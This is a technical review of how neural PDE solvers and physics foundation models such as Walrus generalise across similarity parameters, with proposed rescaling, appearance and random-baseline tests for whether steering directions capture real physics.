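The networks in PhysBiasBench had to learn on their own that a change of scale does not change the physics. *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Lanthaler and colleagues, 2025) builds this knowledge into the training by cutting and stretching existing examples to make new ones.

If a square half as wide is cut from a simulated flow in a square box at a Reynolds number of 1,000, the fluid in it obeys the same equation, with the values along its edges as boundary conditions. Halving the width halves the Reynolds number based on width to 500. Stretching the cut-out to the full width without changing the times is a move along a unit-scaling direction, so the Reynolds number stays at 500. One simulation at 1,000 therefore contains correct examples at 500, 250 and every value in between, without running the solver again. During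 training, an extra penalty measures how far the network's forecast for the stretched piece is from the known solution there.

Going up in scale is harder, because nobody has solved the larger problem. For two of their four equations, Li and colleagues used the network to predict the solution on a larger domain, then penalised any difference between that prediction and the network's predictions for parts of that domain. They could not do this for fluid flow because they had no way to generate realistic larger starting fields, so all the extra flow examples had Reynolds numbers below 1,000.

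They also prove that consistency between scales is a strong constraint, at least for equations like the one for steady water flow through porous ground. If a network gives the right answer for nearly uniform ground, and its answers for pieces always agree with its answers for wholes, then it must give the right answer for all ground whose permeability varies smoothly, because such ground looks almost uniform up close.

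The table shows the percentage errors for flow. Li and colleagues trained all the networks at a Reynolds number of 1,000 and gave them ten past frames as input. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) is a standard architecture that processes a field as a sum of waves. The scale-informed network is a modified FNO that also receives the Reynolds number.

| Network | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
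|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 18.3 |
| FNO, rescaled examples | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| Scale-informed | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Scale-informed, rescaled examples | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 11.5 |

Li and colleagues' method improves forecasts across the whole range from 250 to 10,000, and they conclude that it generalises from 1,000 to that range. But at 10,000 the best network's error is still 12 times its error at 1,000. Their main result, an error reduction of 34% against ordinary FNOs, is an average over all four equations. The method also takes about twice as long to train.

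More surprisingly, the ordinary FNO did well at Reynolds numbers of 250 and 500 without any rescaled examples. The grids suggest a simpler explanation than the network having discovered similarity unaided. The test flows at 250, 500 and 1,000 had 32, 64 and 128 grid points per side, so the Reynolds number per grid cell was 7.8 in all three. For a network that works from cell to cell, the flow at 250 may have resembled a corner of the flow at 1,000. The errors grew at the higher Reynolds numbers, where the value per cell was also higher: about 16 at 2,000 and 4,000, and about 20 at 10,000. The grids can't be the whole explanation, since the error more than doubled between 2,000 and 4,000 while the value per cell stayed the same. But this is the kind of pattern one would expect from a forecaster that relies on grid-based ratios.

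The effects of the method's two parts are easier to distinguish in the results for Burgers' equation. In these tests, the networks received a starting field and the boundary values over the coming interval, but no earlier frames from which to estimate the viscosity. These errors are also in percent.

| Network | ν = 1/100 | ν = 1/200 | ν = 1/400 (training) | ν = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 28.6 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
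| FNO, rescaled examples | 27.8 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| Scale-informed | 24.9 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Scale-informed, rescaled examples | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Providing the viscosity or training on rescaled examples did little alone. A network trained at only one viscosity cannot learn what that input means, and without the viscosity, a network trained on rescaled examples cannot tell which rule applies to each one. Doing both reduced the error at 1/200 by a factor of more than six. These networks could therefore use similarity, but the researchers had to supply both the rescaled examples and the parameter that connects them. For flow, Li and colleagues sometimes found the parameter unnecessary because the network could infer it from the ten past frames it received.

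The method also fails to extrapolate to higher wavenumbers for the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves. Training covered wavenumbers of 5, 10 and 25. At a wavenumber of 1, the combined method cut the FNO's error from 137% to 9%. At 50, every network in the main comparison had an error above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere, and the best variant in a separate test of the architecture still had an error of 94%. A piece of a known solution is a valid example of a smaller problem, but it contains no information about patterns that appear only when more waves fit into the box.

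A common approach is to give the network the parameter's value. Shokar, Kerswell and Haynes (2025), in *Conditioning on PDE Parameters to Generalise Deep Learning Emulation*, first trained a network at a single parameter value, then fine-tuned it on a smaller set of runs that covered a range of values. During fine-tuning, the parameter controlled how the network scaled and shifted its activations. One of their test systems, the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, has only one parameter after rescaling, the domain length, so the network in effect received the system's only similarity parameter. It captured the behaviour at values between those in the fine-tuning data. This interpolation is useful, but a network could achieve it by learning a smooth dependence on an input number, without learning how the system rescales.

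### From a simulation to a laboratory tank

The transfer that matters most in practice is from simulations to real fluids, and there the similarity parameters often do not match. Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, tested Walrus on such a case, the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. It occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a light one. Fingers of each fluid push into the other, and a turbulent mixing layer forms and thickens. At late times its thickness h grows as

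h ∝ α A g t²

where g is gravity, t is time and A, the Atwood number, is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. The growth coefficient α is dimensionless. If the layer eventually forgot everything except A, g and t, dimensional analysis would make α the same in all experiments with the same Atwood number. It isn't. Idealised simulations mostly give 0.02 to 0.03, and most laboratory experiments give 0.06 to 0.07. At 0.07 the layer is 3.5 times as thick as at 0.02 after the same time.

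Physicists have argued about this discrepancy for decades. The leading explanation is that simulations and experiments start differently. Simulations usually begin with short ripples, which have to merge before larger structures can form. In the laboratory, pulling out the barrier between the fluids leaves large-scale motions that start growing at once. Another candidate is the Schmidt number, which is about 700 for the brine in these experiments and near 1 in many simulations. At equal viscosity, diffusion would blur the boundary between the fluids about 26 times as widely in the simulation, weakening the density contrast that drives the flow. Some simulation codes also smear the boundary for numerical reasons.

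Mukhopadhyay and colleagues pretrained a copy of Walrus without any Rayleigh–Taylor data and fine-tuned it on ten vertical slices of a single simulation. When they started the fine-tuned network from slices of another simulation, the forecast settled near an α of 0.02, as it should. When they started it from the first two frames of laboratory experiments, α rose into the laboratory band near 0.07. Even with only one laboratory frame, α rose well above 0.02. Without fine-tuning, the network produced no realistic Rayleigh–Taylor flow from either kind of frame, so what it had learned about buoyancy from other training data, such as Rayleigh–Bénard convection, was not enough.

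The researchers divided the velocities by a typical falling speed, √(AgH), where H is the size of the domain, before giving them to the network. This removed much of the difference in scale between the tank and the simulation, so Walrus did not have to learn that part of the similarity. But no rescaling can remove the difference between a Schmidt number of 700 and one of 1. The paper describes values near 1 as standard but does not give the value for the fine-tuning simulations. If it was also near 1, the network forecast a flow whose Schmidt number was hundreds of times higher than any in its fine-tuning data.

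This result does not show that Walrus accounts for the Schmidt number, because the growth of the whole layer may depend little on it. The measurements also hide much of the difference between brine and a fluid with a Schmidt number of 1, which lies in the finest streaks of salt. At a Schmidt number of 700, these streaks are about 26 times thinner than the smallest eddies, while the sheet of laser light that makes the flow visible is at least about as thick as those eddies, so the frames blur the streaks. The result does suggest that a useful forecast of one quantity requires equality only in the similarity parameters on which that quantity depends.

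Mukhopadhyay and colleagues go further and conclude that the network learned how late growth depends on the starting state. It could hardly have learned this from the fine-tuning data, which came from one simulation that started with about 32 ripples across the box. A simpler explanation is that the network learned a decent rule for a single time step, which would produce different growth when applied to a different starting state. A numerical solver does the same, and nobody would say that it contains a rule for α. This would still be a success at same-equation transfer, and it supports the view that the starting state causes much of the discrepancy.

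The success could also be partly accidental. The researchers computed α from the square of the speed at which the layer thickens, so at the same thickness, a forecast that thickens 87% too fast has an α of 0.07 instead of 0.02. Noisy and unfamiliar frames might push a network into such an error. The early part of the forecasts did not match the experiments, and there were only three test experiments. However, a related three-dimensional network, fine-tuned only on unstable layers, correctly slowed the growth when it started from a stably layered fluid, though by somewhat less than the reference simulation, so unfamiliar input does not always speed up growth. A series of simulations that start with more and more large-scale motion could settle the question by showing whether the network's α rises along with theirs.

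### Accurate forecasts with the wrong dynamics

A growth coefficient summarises a whole flow in one number, so a model can get the coefficient right and still get the flow wrong. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, measured how often this happens. They used Kolmogorov flow, a chaotic flow in which tiny differences between two starting states grow until the results look unrelated. They made 256 slightly different copies of each of 48 starting states and followed them all with a numerical solver and 12 neural forecasters, having discarded four others that forecast badly.

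At each step they also restarted the solver from the network's own predicted state. The difference between the solver's next state and the network's is the error the network added in that step. The rest of the total error comes from earlier errors that the flow has enlarged or shrunk, so a network can have a low total because the flow shrank its errors. An FNO had the lowest total error over the first 100 steps, but after step 140 its forecasts blew up in 3 of the 48 cases. In the worst of these, 50 of the 256 copies failed. Between steps 60 and 100, the copies that later failed had almost the same total errors as those that survived, but the errors they added at each step were consistently larger.

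Most of the networks also poorly reproduced the spatial patterns in which the copies drift apart. Between steps 50 and 90, about three patterns typically account for 90% of the differences between copies. One convolutional network, a U-Net that receives four past frames, got the overall spread right to within about 5% and also needed three patterns, but they were mostly the wrong ones. Their overlap with the solver's patterns was only 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. The FNO reached 0.62. Most of the networks' patterns overlapped far less with the solver's than those of a numerical solver on a coarser grid did, so a lack of resolution does not explain the failure.

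Errors can cancel, and this is clearest for rare events. Li, Song and colleagues counted how often an intense vortex covered at least 0.5% of the box. A U-Net that receives one past frame matched the solver's overall frequency to within 0.5%. But it predicted too many events in some cases and times and too few in others, and the excess and the shortfall each came to about 41% of the true frequency. In one case, the solver produced a lasting vortex in one group of copies and none in another. Ten of the 11 networks in this comparison predicted no vortex in the first group. The other predicted one in every copy of the first group, but also about 70% of the time in the second.

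They conclude that better forecast accuracy does not necessarily mean more faithful dynamics. The evidence comes from a single flow with fixed viscosity and force, so it doesn't test rescaling or a change of parameters. But it does show that such tests should measure more than average error. If two systems are dynamically similar, nearby starting states must also separate along the same patterns and at the same rate after rescaling. Neither PhysBiasBench nor the laboratory comparison checked this.

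Training for accuracy can make this kind of agreement worse. One of the architectures, DPOT, is trained to predict the clean next frame from inputs with added noise. It had lower forecast errors than a version trained without noise, but it drew the copies too close together. Training with noise teaches the network to ignore small differences between inputs, including those that the real flow would amplify.

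## Tests that separate abstraction from reuse of surface features

A network can forecast a growth coefficient correctly because its errors cancel, and a steered forecast can contain a convincing vortex for reasons unrelated to rotation. To find out why a direction works in a second system, researchers need test cases where the possible explanations predict different results.

### Three explanations of transfer

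A concept direction that transfers between systems may track a similarity parameter, such as the Reynolds number. It may instead track a dynamical structure that the systems share without sharing a dimensionless number, such as the growth of a small disturbance or the reduced equation that describes different systems near a threshold. Or it may track a pattern's appearance, such as curled arms or soft edges, regardless of the process that produces it.

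| Test | Similarity parameter | Shared dynamics | Look of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled copy of a flow, same frame interval | same reading | reading may change with the pace | same reading for matching snapshots |
| Same picture, different Reynolds number | different reading | different if viscosity affects the process | same reading |
| Different picture, same parameters | same reading | same if the same process is under way | different reading |
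| Equal push in two systems that both have the number | number changes by the same factor | the process gets stronger, by no fixed factor | similar change in the picture |
| Push in a system without the number | no meaningful effect | works where the process exists | works where the network can produce the pattern |

The gliders that turned into spirals belong in the last row. Chemical reactions have no Reynolds number, so the result is evidence against a similarity parameter explaining the vortex direction. Shared dynamics and appearance both predict success there, so the result doesn't help to choose between them.

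### A rescaling test with three runs

Consider three shear flows that start from the same pattern, each in a box of width L = 1.

| Run | U | ν | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| B | 2 | 0.0002 | 10,000 |
| C | 2 | 0.0001 | 20,000 |

Run B looks like run A played at double speed. If u(x, t) is the velocity in A, then 2u(x, 2t) is the velocity in B. To check this, put it into the momentum equation, where p is pressure divided by density:

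∂u/∂t + u · ∇u = −∇p + ν∇²u

The velocity doubles and changes twice as fast, so ∂u/∂t becomes four times as large. The term u · ∇u contains the velocity twice, so it also grows fourfold. The viscous term does too, because both the velocity and ν double. If the pressure also becomes four times as large, every term grows by the same factor and the equation still holds. The dye's diffusivity must also double to keep the Schmidt number the same.

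In run C, the viscous term only doubles, so friction matters half as much as in A and B. While the flow moves one box width, a ripple with a wavelength of 0.1 weakens by about a third in A and B but by only 18% in C.

| What the direction follows | Runs with equal readings | Run that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Reynolds number | A and B | C |
| Viscosity | A and C | B |
| Speed | B and C | A |
| Look of a single early snapshot | A, B and C | none |

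Viscosity and the Reynolds number are the same label in The Well, so a probe trained on it could follow either one, and runs B and C would distinguish them. For run B, the probe would predict 10,000 if it follows the Reynolds number and 5,000 if it follows viscosity. For run C, it would predict 20,000 or 10,000, respectively.

Equal readings for A and B could still reflect only appearance, because matching snapshots of the two runs show the same picture. Runs B and C are a better test. They start from the same picture and move at the same speed, so at first they differ only in the fading of fine detail.

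The difficulty of the test depends on how the network scales its inputs. The network in *Walrus* (McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) divides each field by its root-mean-square value over the whole input history, which removes the factor of 2 in velocity and the factor of 4 in pressure. Halving the frame interval for B as well would make its input identical to A's, so the interval has to stay the same in all three runs.

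If the frame intervals are equal, B's normalised frames are every second frame of A, so the experimenter can produce B by skipping frames. The experimenter can even do the whole test with The Well's existing runs, using a factor of 5 instead of 2.

| Stands in for | Reynolds number | Frames used | Effective U | Effective ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | every frame | 1 | 0.0001 |
| B | 10,000 | every fifth frame | 5 | 0.0005 |
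| C | 50,000 | every fifth frame | 5 | 0.0001 |

The histories for A and B should end on the same frame. Walrus takes six frames at a time, so A could use frames 26 to 31 and B could use frames 6, 11, 16, 21, 26 and 31. The probe should be trained only on consecutive frames. If its training data also included skipped frames with the correct labels, it could learn weights that cancel the effect of skipping, and the test would show only that such weights exist.

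Walrus could pass simply because it was trained on rescaled flows. McCabe and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen intervals of one to five frames, so that it would have to infer time and velocity scales from the history. After normalisation, this amounts to training on dynamically similar copies of each flow, without labelling them as similar. Testing on every tenth frame would show whether the invariance extends beyond the training range. In a comparison of half-size models, random intervals combined with random orientations in three dimensions made forecasts worse on the training systems but better on new ones. Training on rescaled copies may therefore help transfer, although the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the changes of orientation.

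Networks that use one fixed scale for each field have to learn more of the invariance than networks that scale each sample separately. *Kastor* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for physics models, found that scaling each sample separately gave better forecasts over short periods, while a fixed scale gave better ones over longer periods. A researcher could run the rescaling test on both kinds of network to see how much of the invariance comes from the preprocessing.

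With L fixed at 1, the test covers only changes in time scale. Enlarging the box and its grid together would leave the input the same, so it would not test changes in length. But The Well's shear flow is periodic, meaning that whatever leaves on one side enters on the other, so four copies in a two-by-two block are also an exact solution. Keeping every second grid point fits the block into the original grid but loses some fine detail. The Reynolds number is the same as before if it is calculated from the size of the vortices, but twice as large if it is calculated from the width of the box. A probe's reading would show which length the network uses, if it uses either.

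### Taking the diffusion direction to convection

The rescaling test uses only one equation. Fear and colleagues did not try moving the diffusion direction from shear flow to convection, which would test transfer between two systems that share a diffusion term. The direction is the difference between shear flows with the same viscosity but tracer diffusivities that differ by a factor of 50. For the convection run from the steering experiments, a tenfold drop in the Prandtl number has two possible references, which differ in heat diffusivity κ.

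| Case | Rayleigh number | Prandtl number | ν | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Prandtl number changes alone | 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 0.000032 | 0.000032 |
| Heat diffusivity changes alone | 100,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The direction comes from runs with equal viscosities, so if it represents diffusivity, the steered forecast should match the last row. Someone who kept the Rayleigh number constant, as seems natural, would compare the forecast with the wrong simulation. The reference simulations should also start from the same state as the forecast.

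Suppose the network represents the logarithm of the diffusivity along a straight line. Adding the full direction then raises the logarithm by log 50, whatever its starting value, which multiplies the diffusivity by 50. A tenfold increase needs log 10 / log 50, or about 0.59, of the direction in both shear flow and convection. Such factors do not depend on the units of each dataset. If the network instead stored the diffusivity itself, adding the full direction would always raise it by the same amount, about 0.0001. That would multiply a diffusivity of 0.00001 by 11, but one of 0.0001 by only 2.

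An experimenter can measure the shift by finding the reference simulation that best matches each steered forecast, then plotting the logarithm of its diffusivity against the size of the push. If the direction encodes a similarity parameter, the lines for the two systems should have the same slope. The steering strength α in Fear and colleagues' formula is the wrong measure of the push, because the push also depends on the square of the length of the activations. If the activations in convection are 20% longer than in shear flow, the same α gives a push that is 44% larger.

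**What to measure.** The Nusselt number is the total heat transport divided by what conduction alone would carry, and it equals the temperature gradient at the wall divided by the average gradient. *Scaling relations for heat and momentum transport in sheared Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (2024) includes three-dimensional simulations without shear in which, at a Rayleigh number of ten million, the Nusselt number is 15.3 at a Prandtl number of 0.5 and 16.1 at a Prandtl number of 5. So a forecast could have about the right wall gradient even if its Prandtl number were wrong by a factor of 10. The Rayleigh number has a larger effect. At a Prandtl number of 1, lowering it from a billion to a hundred million reduces the Nusselt number from 61.8 to 30.7. If these values are a fair guide to The Well's two-dimensional flows, the wall gradient should roughly halve when only the heat diffusivity changes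 and stay about the same when only the Prandtl number changes.

A second measurement should be of fine detail. Where the flow stretches a sheet of warm fluid, the sheet settles at a thickness proportional to the square root of the diffusivity, so a tenfold increase in diffusivity should make it about three times as thick. The overall pattern is less useful, since *Supergranule aggregation* (2023) reports that convection under a constant heat flux gathers into very large structures at every Prandtl number from 0.01 to 100. Besides the Nusselt number, the simulations record the typical speed, the size of the temperature structures, and the finest scales of velocity and temperature. Each of these could be used to check a steered forecast.

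The experimenter should also derive a diffusion direction within convection, from the runs in the first and last rows of the table, as a baseline for the direction from shear flow. If the shear-flow direction needs three times as large a push as the convection direction to produce the same change in diffusivity, the two systems share only part of the representation. The test compares effects rather than angles between directions because the angles depend on the coordinates of the activations.

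### When success is only blurring

Even a correct shift in diffusivity could come from a direction that blurs everything. Smoothing a field with a Gaussian filter gives the same result as letting it diffuse for a certain time. Steering acts at every step of the forecast, so a direction that slightly blurs a single passive field each time would be equivalent to real diffusion and would widen edges at the same rate.

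The other fields can reveal the difference. Raising the heat diffusivity should not smooth the velocity directly, although the velocity will change later because buoyancy drives the flow. Shear flow allows a stricter test because the tracer there has no effect on the velocity. Applying the direction derived in convection back in shear flow should soften the tracer's edges without changing the velocity.

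An experimenter could also subtract the direction in a forecast that starts with a soft boundary between two layers of dye, both moving parallel to the boundary. Lower diffusivity should make the boundary widen more slowly, but it cannot sharpen it, because this flow does not squeeze the layers together. If the boundary sharpens, the direction controls how crisp the picture looks rather than how fast the dye spreads.

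### Random directions are not neutral

Every steering result needs a comparison with random directions of equal size, because adding a random direction also changes what a network does. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured behaviour of a language model by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real direction shifted it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, always in the intended way. The gap was much smaller in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), where the score on maths problems in 12 languages was 62.4 with random vectors of matching length and 65.9 with the real ones. The researchers had searched for the best layer and strength, and they note that this can partly adapt even a random direction to the task. Fear and colleagues tried several strengths, so random directions in Walrus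 should get the same number of attempts.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a network by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues adjusted each vector until it changed a language model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In a physics model, one could adjust each vector until it changes forecasts of an unrelated system, such as sound waves in a maze, by the same amount before counting vortices.

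Random directions are also an easy comparison because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the real one. The stricter comparison by Luo and colleagues, which swaps labels within pairs, can produce directions that are too similar to the real one. In their main test, a quarter of these directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and those with higher cosines tended to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.94). All four that outperformed the real direction had cosines above 0.80. Because a real direction can fail this comparison against near copies of itself, Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines too. The Well suits this control because its 40 starting arrangements give 40 matched pairs for the diffusion direction.

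Those 40 arrangements would also show how reliable the steering is. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested 36 behaviours and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way, and when the two groups were well separated along the average difference. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about predicting success. They argue that because concepts overlap, a push also has a sideways part, which can help or hinder the change in a particular example, and that the difference between the groups cannot be used to predict which will happen. Both results are reasons for physics studies to publish a success rate over many starting states alongside the best-looking forecast.

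### Controls for appearance

Concern that networks rely on surface appearance predates physics models. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed image classifiers pictures with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, and the networks usually classified them as elephants. In 2020 they called this shortcut learning, where a network relies on a cue that works on familiar data but fails elsewhere. Harshay Shah and colleagues argued that year that training favours the simplest cue available. Chu and colleagues cite both 2020 papers as reasons to doubt that low forecast error shows physical understanding.

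Shear flow allows an exact version of the test image that shows a cat with elephant skin. Because the dye is passive, an experimenter can add any dye pattern to any flow and still satisfy the equations. A dye spiral painted onto smooth parallel layers looks like a vortex but doesn't move like one, while a real vortex with plain stripes added moves like a vortex but doesn't look like one. A direction for rotation should follow the velocity in both cases. If its reading follows the dye instead, the direction encodes the flow's appearance.

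The Well also supplies pairs of runs that look alike but differ in their parameters. Two runs from the same starting arrangement, one at a Reynolds number of 10,000 and one at 500,000, have nearly the same first frames. Playing a run backwards with the velocities reversed gives another such pair, since every snapshot still looks natural but diffusion now concentrates the dye instead of spreading it. Conversely, two runs with different starting arrangements can look different but have the same Reynolds and Schmidt numbers. A direction for the Reynolds number should separate the runs that look alike and give the same reading for the runs that share their parameters.

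One can also build directions from altered images. The difference between blurred and original frames gives a blur direction, and the difference between a film of a slowly turning image and a still of it gives a turning direction that involves no fluid dynamics. If the blur direction changes convection in the same way as the diffusion direction, there is little reason to think the diffusion direction represents physics. The case that the vortex direction represents fluid dynamics is likewise much weaker if the turning direction also converts gliders into spirals.

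The last control for appearance is a vision model that has never trained on physics. A researcher would show it shear flows with and without vortices, compute the difference in its activations, and check whether this direction separates spirals from gliders in the chemical data. If it does so as well as Walrus's direction, visual resemblance is enough to explain that part of the transfer. The comparison covers only read-out, since a vision model does not forecast chemistry. The closest published result is from the single-snapshot network in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, which is not quite the same control because it trained on fluid images.

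### What untrained networks achieve

Some apparent structure comes from a network's architecture and inputs alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that common methods for explaining networks, including probes and sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistical methods detected apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish.

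Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoder features from trained and random-weight language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A second language model described what each feature responds to, and the feature was scored by how well that model could predict its activity from the description. For the larger models, features from random weights scored about as well as features from the trained network. But features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while those of trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues call for direct measures of how abstract features are. A rough equivalent for Walrus would be to count the physical systems in which a feature is active and compare that with the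 same count in a network with random weights.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the trained language model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known true features, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. A convincing label for an autoencoder feature in Walrus would therefore be weak evidence that the network itself uses that feature.

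Physics offers targets that are harder to match by accident. Patil and colleagues found that smooth solutions of the heat equation did not distinguish between networks, because untrained networks and networks trained on other equations represented them as well as the network trained on the heat equation did. Sharp fronts separated the networks clearly. The rescaling test also needs an untrained baseline, because normalisation gives runs A and B the same pictures at matching times, so even random weights may produce similar readings. Heap and colleagues' results suggest drawing the random weights with the same mean and spread as the trained ones, since these matched the trained networks more closely than the weights from the start of training did.

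### Failing the test does not prove surface reuse

A direction that gives different readings for runs A and B does not track the Reynolds number, but it may still represent real dynamics. For example, the growth rate of a ripple on a thin shear layer depends mainly on the difference in speed across the layer divided by the layer's width, and viscosity hardly affects it at a Reynolds number of 10,000. Per frame, the ripple grows twice as fast in runs B and C as in A. A direction that tracks this growth rate would group B with C and fail the similarity test, even though it describes how the flow evolves and would be useful in other unstable systems.

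The rescaling test could also fail because the model represents transport and diffusion separately, because its representation of the Reynolds number is curved, or because a coarse grid adds friction. The test may also be too weak to detect a direction that exists. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by showing that a direction for continuing English text in French passed their strictest comparison. The equivalent check in physics would use a network that receives the Reynolds number as an input. If the test does not find the number even in that network, a negative result for Walrus would be only weak evidence that Walrus lacks such a direction.

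Evidence that a direction reuses surface features has to come from cases where appearance and dynamics conflict. A direction would be a good candidate for surface reuse if it followed a spiral painted on a smooth flow and had the same effects as a direction built from turning images. Failure to follow a dimensionless number does not separate the two explanations, because a direction based on either shared dynamics or appearance could fail in this way.

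### Judging abstraction in other models

Physics, unlike most concepts in language, has an invariance that people can specify in advance without looking at the network. The equations determine when two runs are the same flow, and people can use them to generate as many such pairs as they want. A solver can also compute what a change in viscosity should do, which gives a result to check the network against.

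No comparable rule determines which two texts are equally honest. Translations and paraphrases come close, but someone has to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same, and that judgment can be unreliable. Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge with three human raters and found that it agreed with them too poorly to pass their calibration test. The contrast used to build a direction can also mislead. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that vectors built from correct and wrong answers depend on how far apart the answers lie in activation space. Sources with larger gaps gave longer vectors and stronger effects, but much of the difference in effects disappeared when the vectors had equal lengths. A researcher could easily mistake the stronger effects for evidence of a clearer concept.

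Some fields outside physics also have exact invariances. A computer program behaves the same after someone renames its variables, and a debt is the same amount whether stated in euros or in cents. In these cases, researchers can write down which inputs must give equal readings before examining any activations. For concepts like honesty, they can still test against explicit rival explanations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends. They would choose the most plausible superficial cue, such as a formal tone, and collect formal lies and casual truths before testing the direction.
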